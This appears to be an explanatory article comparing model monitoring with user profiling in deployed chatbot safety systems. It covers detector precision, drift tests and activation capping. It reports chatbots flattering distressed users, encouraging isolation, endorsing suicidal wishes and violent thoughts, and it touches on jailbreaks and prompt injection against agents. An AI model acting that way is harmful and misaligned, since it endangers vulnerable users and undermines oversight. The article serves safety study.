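# Monitoring the model versus profiling the user in deployed AI safety systems

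## What each design reads, remembers and does

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep checking for danger after release. A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to be a helpful and harmless assistant. A safety system can monitor this model or profile the user. Model monitoring checks the model's answers or internal state for departures from the behaviour the company intended. User profiling assesses a person's intent, traits or risk from what that person writes and does. Both can run on the same conversation at once and produce quite different assessments of it.

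In an example conversation of forty turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it, a man who has lost his job asks a chatbot for help with an application letter. Around the tenth turn, he mentions that he has stopped sleeping, and the chatbot replies kindly. At the twentieth, he says that his sister is working against him. The chatbot points out that nothing he has described shows this, but agrees with him when he insists. At the thirtieth, it tells him that few people understand him the way it does. Near the end, he writes that he is done talking to other people and wants to leave everything behind, and the chatbot calls this brave.

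The example is invented, but it resembles a published test. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user in distress talk to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The model answered cautiously at first, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and ended by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. Conversation length also matters. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-turn test that OpenAI ran on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of desirable answers from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell as the conversation grew, while the October version's share was steadier.

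### Two records of the same conversation

Model monitoring would produce a record about the chatbot, for example by having another model grade the conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, an automated judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions and attached verbatim excerpts to justify each score. The dimensions include failing to challenge suicidal thinking enough and unprompted sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user more than the evidence supports.

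The judge also has to read the man's messages, because whether agreement is a fault depends on what he said. It must also distinguish giving in from being kind. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores these on separate axes. One is whether the model holds a supported position when the user merely insists, and the other is whether it acknowledges what the user feels. On these criteria, the sympathy at turn ten is fine, but the reversal at turn twenty is a failure. A chatbot that lectured the man about evidence and ignored his sleeplessness would have failed on the second axis.

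The scores from successive turns of a conversation, or steps of a task, form a trajectory of the model's behaviour. Here the trajectory shows drift, a gradual movement away from what the model was trained or instructed to do, and the natural response is to correct the model. Lu and colleagues did this without needing to assess what sort of person the user was. They replayed their simulated user's messages while holding the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text) within their normal range. This time the model suggested that the user also seek out other people, and it treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

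User profiling would record that the man was not sleeping, had quarrelled with his sister, had withdrawn from others and had shown possible suicidal intent in the last few turns. The record need not mention the chatbot's flattery. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes similar records called "safety summaries", short factual notes that the company keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations when a serious safety concern comes up. If the man had signed up for the feature in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a human reviewer might also send a brief notice, without any of the transcript, to a friend he had chosen. If he had written about hurting his sister, the case could have ended in a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative.

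### What a system reads, how far it combines signals, and what follows

Choosing between monitoring the model and profiling the user involves at least three separate design choices. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a similar list for systems that monitor AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. The list covers what information the monitor receives, whether it keeps state from one step to the next, and whether it evaluates the content of the conversation or the agent's action.

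A system can read the user's words, the model's answers, the model's activations, or some combination of these. Pramod and colleagues favor reading the agent's own responses, arguing that a harmful message does nothing until the agent acts on it. Their argument is clearest when the user is innocent. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email that the agent opens, a system that searches the user's messages for bad intent will find none, but the agent's next action will reveal the attack.

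Activations can show something that the text does not. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) is a user study of a display that turns activations into trait scores for each turn. In one conversation, the replies read as supportive, but the model's empathy score was negative on every turn and fell sharply at the sixth. The participant ignored the display and rated the model as fully empathetic. This is a single case, and the disagreement alone does not establish whether the score or the participant's rating was right.

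A system can read a model's activations and still be monitoring the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. A classifier is a model that sorts text or activations into categories such as harmful and harmless. The paper compares classifiers that read the exchange as text with simple probes that read activations, and the probes are meant to catch a user's attempt at misuse. A user profile can also be built without most of what the user said. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account and the usual hours of activity among the signals for guessing whether someone is under 18.

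Systems also differ in how far they combine signals. A system can assess one exchange without retaining it, follow one conversation, pool many conversations under one user account (account-level aggregation), or combine signals beyond the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for business customers, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious traffic if it has not given each of its end users a separate identifier.

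Pooling more of a user's messages reveals patterns that no single message shows, but a mistake can then affect more of that user's requests. OpenAI explains on a help page that a series of requests flagged as risky in cybersecurity or biology can lead to extra checks on every request from that account, including requests about other subjects. When the subject is the model, a company can add up failures across millions of accounts regardless of whose they were, for example to estimate how often a new version gives poor answers to people in distress.

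Designers must also decide how a system responds to a signal. From mildest to most severe, the responses are a changed answer, a switch to a weaker model, human review, temporary loss of access, a ban, and a referral. Even for mild responses, designers have to work out how detection should lead to action. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested whether feeding reminders back into the conversation could slow a model's drift. Using drift measurements to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. The largest reduction in drift came when the measurements shaped what the reminder addressed, but even then the model's behaviour kept declining.

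Because these choices are separate, mixed designs are common. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that reads only the model's answers, as a model monitor would, but stores its findings under a user ID. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check files and search results that the user never typed, and it is also adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards.

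| System | What it reads | How far it combines signals | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | the model's activations | not beyond the current answer | a changed answer |
| Safety summaries (OpenAI) | conversations, for signs of distress or harmful intent | several conversations of one user, for a limited time | a changed answer |
| Fallback classifiers (Anthropic) | the request and everything else the model reads | one conversation, plus account trust signals | a weaker model or a block |
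| *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman) | the model's answers | all conversations under one user ID | a flag on the user |

Safety summaries and activation capping differ most in what they read and remember, but both only change the reply. So a finding about one part of a system, such as that it detects intent poorly, does not apply to the other parts.

### Intent, character and accrued capability

User profiling can aim at several easily confused things. One is intent, which is what a user is trying to achieve and which a system can only infer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask about those components, and a poisoner aware of this will imitate a pharmacologist's wording.

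Character covers a person's lasting traits, regardless of what they want today. Suppose a woman writes violent fiction with a chatbot every night for a month. A system that refuses one passage because it contains usable instructions is judging that request, while a system that marks her account as belonging to a violent person is judging her character. The mark will affect how the system treats her next question about kitchen knives. Morrin and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, doubt that text can support such judgements. They write that people in very different states can use similar language, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

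Accrued capability means the harmful components a user has obtained from the model, whatever reason the user gave. Someone who has collected the parts of a phishing kit over several conversations has the kit, even if they said each request was for a class project. Isak and Dressman want systems to track this separately from intent, because a user can easily reword a prompt without changing what the outputs contain.

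Over the forty-turn conversation, the man gains no added capability to cause harm. He gets an application letter and a lot of flattery. Any danger lies in his state of mind and the chatbot's conduct, and a list of harmful outputs would miss both.

### Measuring a detector

The same few numbers describe any detector, whichever design it serves. The base rate is the share of users or conversations in which the harm sought is really present. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate may change materially. Apply that rate to 200,000 users and add an imaginary detector that catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone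 else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with such indicators | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Users without them | 1,997 | 197,703 | 199,700 |
| Total | 2,237 | 197,763 | 200,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags (240 of 300, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (1,997 of 199,700, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real (240 of 2,237, or about 11%). Nearly nine in ten flagged cases are therefore harmless, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless cases.

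How much this matters depends on what happens to the 1,997. It matters little if they see a helpline number they did not need. A false accusation is a false positive that attributes wrongdoing to a person and is then acted on, for instance by banning an account.

For model monitoring, the rows of the table would be conversations, and the base rate would be the share in which the model departed from its intended behaviour. That share can be very different from the base rate for user profiling. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The study included those users because they had been harmed, so the figure does not show how common sycophancy is in ordinary conversations.

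All of these measures depend on someone being able to tell which cases are real. That is difficult even for a model's answers, which can be read in full. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A user's intent is harder to judge because it is not in the transcript, and checking a guess about it requires outside evidence, such as an interview or what the person later did.

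### The case for each design

People who favour monitoring the model can argue that the conversation itself may cause harm, in users nobody would have identified beforehand. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A chatbot biased towards agreement can still lead this user to high confidence in a false belief. A search for fragile or irrational people would miss this user, because the fault lies in the chatbot's replies. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied also support the argument, since the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. The company can see and change all of those replies without deciding whether the user is ill, dangerous or lying, and without accusing anyone if an alarm about the model proves false.

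One argument for profiling the user is that the right answer to some requests depends on who is asking. Morrin and colleagues reproduce a test prompt in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of tall bridges. The list would be a good answer for a tourist. To recognize the risk here, a system has to form some view of the user's state, and the remark about the job may be in last week's conversation. OpenAI reports that carrying safety context across conversations improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, in internal tests that it built to be hard. Another argument is that correcting the model will not stop some people. A user with a settled plan will go ahead even if the model refuses every dangerous request. A friend, a reviewer or the police can step in only if somebody has first made a judgement about the person.

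## How rare harms limit any detector

Nearly nine in ten flags from the hypothetical detector in the previous section were false, and roughly one weekly user in 670 shows the behavior it was looking for. Planned killings are far rarer. Precision falls as the harm gets rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among all users, the detector correctly flags a share *r* × *b* and wrongly flags a share *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

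precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a detector. Developers can estimate in tests how likely a dangerous user is to trigger a flag. The formula uses that estimate to calculate how likely a flagged user is to be dangerous, which is what a reviewer needs to know. Psychologists call the habit of ignoring *b* the base-rate fallacy.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. A detector flags 99% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged case, keeping 90% of the true flags and clearing 99% of the false ones. All figures are invented.

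| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | |
| Flags from the detector | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flags left after review | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |

So even with an excellent detector and careful review, eleven of every twelve remaining suspects are innocent, and the two steps together have missed 109 of the 1,000 planners. Reviewing a million flags at five minutes each would also take about forty people a full year.

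The same calculation can be done in odds, the ratio of real cases to harmless ones, which start at about 1 to 1,000,000. A flag multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, here 990, and surviving review multiplies them by 90 (90% divided by 1%), which gives about 1 to 11. Perfect recall would raise the first multiplier only from 990 to 1,000, but a false positive rate ten times lower would raise it to 9,900. For half of the detector's flags to be right without review, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

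A second round of review with the same error rates would raise precision to 89%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first round's. Both reviewers read the same transcript, so if one wrongly flags a novelist's murder plot, the other may well do the same.

A monitor can have high recall and still be almost useless. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go off course, includes a pattern-matching monitor that caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% of test cases that were rogue. On the same cases, a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and flagged 5.6% of harmless behaviour, for a precision of about 60%.

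### How rare the harms are

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are still the main public figures for users in distress. Besides the 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still relied on OpenAI's release for its estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with the chatbot.

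Faults in the model's answers vary widely in frequency. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Severe faults are much less common. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the exchange could disempower the user, for example by distorting their picture of reality. Anthropic's summary of the work puts severe potential for such distortion at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations.

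For each of these, the table gives the precision of the detector from the invented example, which has 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Harm sought | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in personal guidance | 9% of conversations | 99% |
| Indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 60% |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.077% of conversations | 43% |
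| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 41% |
| Planning violence (invented) | 0.0001% of users | 0.1% |

Model monitoring does well at the top of this table because sycophancy is common, but it loses that advantage when the fault is as rare as psychosis.

The rarity of a harm also depends on whether it is measured by user or by message. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, so the target is seven times rarer for a detector that judges each message separately. The estimates also come from imperfect detection. If the true share of users were 0.07%, a detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of just 0.05% would flag 0.11% of users, and treating every flag as a true case would overstate the problem by about half.

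For some harms, nobody has a good base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict a model's unethical actions before they happen, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. This is the rate of malicious queries from users, which the paper describes as only the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models.

Test results can hide this limit because testers often make half of their cases harmful. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of detectors for hidden intentions in a model's output, GPT-4.1 reached 82% precision and 99% recall in one category on such a balanced set, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%. With the same error rates, precision would have been about 19% if only 5% of the outputs had been bad.

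A detector's false positive rate depends on what the harmless cases look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its precision was 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of cases, and would be 0.4% if they made up 0.1%. At 2%, precision ranged from 11.7% when all the harmless cases were easy to 3.9% when all were hard. For a detector of violent intent, the hard cases would be crime writers, war historians and people describing violence done to them.

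### Checking the same people every week

A detector that runs every week is much more likely to falsely flag a harmless user at some point than one that runs only once. If a harmless user has a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week, and errors are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%. Among a billion such users, that is about 50 million people.

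The errors are usually not independent, because people keep their jobs, hobbies and ways of writing. A woman who writes violent fiction every night may set off the detector most weeks, while her neighbour, who asks about recipes, never does. The yearly total is about 52 million false flags either way, but dependence concentrates them on fewer people. At the extreme, the same million people would get a false flag every week and everyone else would get none.

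This weakens a common safeguard, which is to act only on users with several flags. If the errors were independent, five flags would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the novelist's five flags have one cause, so they are hardly better evidence than the first alone. If the cause is a dialect or a religion, the repeated flags will fall on a whole group. Weekly checks can also miss real planners, since a man who never mentions his plan to the chatbot will pass all of them.

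### How sure to be before acting

A precision of 8% is useless for some purposes and plenty for others. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is real, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

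*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The table applies this rule to the billion-user example, with invented cost ratios.

| Response | C_FP : C_FN | Act above | Detector's flag alone (0.1%) | After review (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening an answer | 1 : 9,999 | 0.01% | act | act |
| Banning the account | 1 : 19 | 5% | do not act | act |
| Calling the police | 1 : 4 | 20% | do not act | do not act |

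Softening an answer does very little harm to a harmless user, so even a poor signal justifies it. The same is true of the banner with helpline details that Anthropic shows in some conversations. A ban can make someone lose their work, and a police visit can do much more harm. OpenAI has said that before it takes its harsher measures, a small trained team with the authority to ban accounts reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others.

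Following the rule can still mean reporting many innocent people. Someone who thinks a missed killing is 99 times as bad as a wrongful police visit gets a threshold of 1%, and would report all of the roughly 10,900 people left after review, including the 10,000 who had planned nothing. That ratio isn't absurd, but C_FN should count only the harm that the action would prevent. Many people who talk about violence would never have carried it out, and the police may be unable to stop some of those who would. A banned user can switch to another chatbot. Each of these facts lowers C_FN and raises the threshold. The rule also treats cases one at a time, so it leaves out harms that grow with the number of reports, such as police time lost to thousands of false reports, or people in distress learning to keep quiet.

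The threshold a developer sets can matter more than a detector's overall score. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect employees who threaten their own company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for their final verdicts, but DeepSeek flagged three people for closer examination and Llama flagged forty-one.

Being too cautious about sending alerts also harms people. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental alert arrived. A high threshold may not have been the cause, but a parent relying on the alerts would be just as uninformed.

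### A sequential test for drift

Model monitoring also involves repeated checks, since a monitor may score every reply in a conversation. A sequential test is a rule for deciding, after each new score, whether the evidence of a change is strong enough to raise an alarm. The best-known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

Suppose a judge scores each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 10, and a healthy conversation averages 2. CUSUM keeps a running total, adding the score minus 3 at each turn. The 3 is the healthy average plus an allowance of 1 for ordinary variation. If the total would fall below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5.

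| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Score minus 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | **6** |

The slightly high score at turn four has no lasting effect because a normal reply follows it. From turn six the scores stay high, and the alarm sounds at turn nine. No single score was alarming, so a rule based on one terrible reply would have missed the drift. A higher alarm threshold would give fewer false alarms but let the chatbot flatter the user for longer. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review, a fallback or the suspension of a feature.

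The difficulty is knowing what counts as normal. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that the classical ways of setting the alarm level require a known or very simple pattern of normal scores, which is impractical for generative AI. Xie stresses that successive replies also depend on one another, because each one becomes part of what the model reads next.

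Sometimes a detector has no period of healthy behavior to learn from. Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn conversations in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, in which models had to track budgets, stock and similar records. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The decline started at the first turn, before any detector could have formed a baseline.

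A single conversation also contains little evidence. For a test that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and catches 80% of real drops, Şenol's bound on the smallest detectable drop in accuracy works out at

(1.64 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of answers scored, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, the last 20 answers of one conversation can reveal a drop of about 24 percentage points. A test that looks again after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so each look needs a stricter standard. With 67 looks, the figure rises to 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations at the same turn brings it back down to 9.

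The main difference between the two designs is whether pooling conversations across users helps. Other people's conversations are evidence about the model they all use, but not about whether a particular person is dangerous. Even a pooled result about the model is limited, since it shows that the model tends to drift by turn thirty but not which users are getting the bad answers.

### Whether an answer is easier to check than an intention

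People who prefer model monitoring often argue that its mistakes are easier to find. A reviewer who doubts an alarm about a model's answer can read that answer. OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations, explain what the model did wrong and quote the evidence, sometimes for faults the user apparently never noticed. A second judge or a human can check the quotation, but no quotation can settle what a user intends. In the billion-user example, the reviewers' success rates of 90% and 99% had to be invented, and a real company could not measure them from transcripts alone.

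The argument holds best for faults that can be identified from the conversation alone. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. A reader can't tell from the transcript how the partner behaves, but can still identify the fault, because the model was more certain than its evidence justified.

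Other faults are harder to see. Şenol could track accuracy only because a separate program worked out the right answer at every turn. The conversations alone gave little sign of a problem. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated attempts at the same question became slightly more alike, and its reasoning contradicted itself only a little more often. People also disagree when they judge tone, as OpenAI's clinicians did. So a model's answers are easier to check than a user's intentions, but they can't always be checked from the transcript alone.

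A more serious objection to monitoring the model is that an answer may have nothing wrong with it and still help someone do harm. A man who asks when an office closes and which doors stay unlocked might be a courier or might be planning an attack, and the correct answer helps him either way. A perfect model monitor would rightly pass that answer, because the model did what its developers intended. Monitoring the model is easier than profiling the user partly because it doesn't require detecting what the user plans to do.

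A longer history can supply some of what is missing, such as a message from last week about wanting to hurt a former colleague who works in that office. In the odds calculation, three independent pieces of evidence, each a hundred times more likely to come from a planner than from anyone else, would raise odds of one to a million to even. OpenAI found that training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs helped within single long conversations as well as across several, with safe responses improving by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. But these tests measured responses to high-risk conversations, so they don't provide a false positive rate for detecting intent.

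A user's history provides more evidence the more independent its parts are. A stated grudge, a recent weapon purchase and a question about a particular door are three fairly separate facts. Twenty questions about poisons from someone writing a detective novel share one innocent explanation, so a system that multiplied the odds for each question as if they were independent would wrongly calculate that the novelist was almost certainly a murderer.

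## Experiments on detecting drift in the model

To detect drift, a monitor needs a measure of how far the model has moved from its usual behaviour. Researchers have looked for one in the model's activations and in its answers to test questions. Other methods check whether each answer is harmful instead of measuring drift. The difference matters because drift and harmful answers can each occur without the other.

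### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built their measure from the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three openly available models. A language model can write in the voices of many characters, and the helpful assistant is its default. The researchers wanted to know where this default character lies among the others.

The researchers started with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They used five prompts to have the model play each role and asked it the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer differently. The researchers used another model to judge how fully each reply played the role, and dropped replies that did not play it at all. They averaged the activations over the remaining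 replies to get a vector, a long list of numbers, for each role. They got a vector for the default assistant from replies to the same questions without any role.

The Assistant Axis is a contrast vector, the difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across fully played roles)

The researchers average a reply's activations and project the average onto this axis. Both are lists of numbers, and projecting means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A high result means the model is close to its default character, and a low one means it has moved away. One projection per turn gives the trajectory of a conversation.

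The axis seems to reflect how the models actually represent characters. The researchers also ran a standard analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without specifying which character was the default. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis, with evaluators and consultants towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

Moving a model along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the assistant end reduced their harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis, cautions that any change to the activations that points partly along the axis will shift the projection.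 It uses random changes to estimate how much of a shift geometry alone would cause. This problem affects experiments that measure only the projection, but not the steering tests by Lu and colleagues, who scored the model's replies.

### Which conversations move the model

The researchers then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. The tested models generally stayed near their default character in coding and writing but drifted from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama drifted more in philosophical discussion than in therapy-like talk.

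These conversations show that drift can happen without a jailbreak, but they don't reliably indicate how often it happens. The simulated users were told that their purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which probably produced more drift than ordinary people would. None of the three tested models was at the frontier even when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

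A separate experiment tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers. The researchers created 2,750 openings by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The correlation between a model's position in the first reply and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

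A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The experiment also shifted the model by giving it an explicit role in the first turn, so it does not show how well the projection would predict harm after thirty turns of gradual drift.

### Activation capping

The intervention that Lu and colleagues call activation capping stops the projection from falling below a set level. Let *h* be the model's activations at one layer, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ the projection and τ the lowest projection allowed. The method replaces *h* with

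*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and *h* = (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 3 below the minimum. The method adds three times *v* to the activations:

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The new projection is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5, which is the minimum. Everything at right angles to the axis stays the same, so the model can keep most of what it was representing about the topic. If the projection had been 6, the formula would have changed nothing.

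The researchers set τ at about the typical value for ordinary assistant replies and capped several neighbouring layers at once, 8 in Qwen and 16 in Llama. They tested the cap on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a jailbreak that told the model to play a malicious character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall overall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

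This is a large effect, but without steering these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests they reported results on, so new tests might show a smaller gain.

The evidence on drift during a conversation consists of a few replayed examples. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen denied that the user was losing touch with reality. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.

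### Whether a drift monitor is reading the user

The projection is harder to treat as a measure of the model alone because the user's latest message predicts it well. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous turn (R² of 0.10).

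The second figure might suggest that drift builds up inside the model, out of view of the latest message. But a model with no memory of its earlier position could produce both figures. Suppose its position depends only on the latest message and some random noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of one message and the next. The message's R² for the change is then

(1 − ρ)² × R² / (2 × (1 − ρ × R²))

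where the R² on the right is the one for position. If that is 0.65 and ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.12, close to what the researchers found. The prediction does badly because the change also depends on the previous message, which it does not include. On this account, the trajectory falls because the user's messages become more personal or more philosophical, and the model responds to each as it comes.

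The experiments support the view that a drift monitor partly measures the user. Messages that preceded low projections disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked what it is like to be an AI, or requested writing in a particular voice. Those before high projections asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. In one conversation, a jailbreak had made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range. If a company stored low projections under each user's account, it would gradually build a list of people who were distressed, interested in machine consciousness or writing fiction, profiling them even if it only meant to monitor the model.

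It is also reasonable to treat the projection as information about the model. The user's latest message leaves 23% to 47% of the variation in position unexplained. Some of what it does explain may have started with the model, because users respond to what they have just read. For example, a chatbot that offers to be someone's only confidant will probably get a more emotional message next. The replays are stronger evidence, because capping changed the answers while the user's words stayed the same. Those words therefore did not make the harmful answers inevitable.

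Both views can be right because they concern different uses of the number. A system can use it to correct the current reply without concluding anything about the person, but storing it builds up a record of what the person talked about.

### The same conversation with different models

Giving many models the same conversation is a good way to separate the model's contribution from the user's. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTEXTECHO* with a real coding session of 1,242 turns. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions, and discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect later measurements. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might reply that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but choose Python after a long session.

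An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. Of 23 models from ten organizations, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Among the models tested at all 12 test points, the difference ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a gain of 0.15. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 points, GPT-6's hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1's result was in between.

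Every model in the main comparison read the same transcript, so the differences in how much they drifted come from the models, not from the user's words. The content of the conversation still matters, because filler text did not have the same effect. But a shuffled session or an unrelated one had about as much effect as the original, so the drift did not depend on one user's story. A Claude model wrote the agent's side of the transcript, so some of the drift measured in other companies' models may come from copying Claude's manner.

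The researchers then studied 57 donated sessions, including writing and research as well as coding. Drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long session with a summary. As in Şenol's conversations, a detector might have no drift-free period to learn from.

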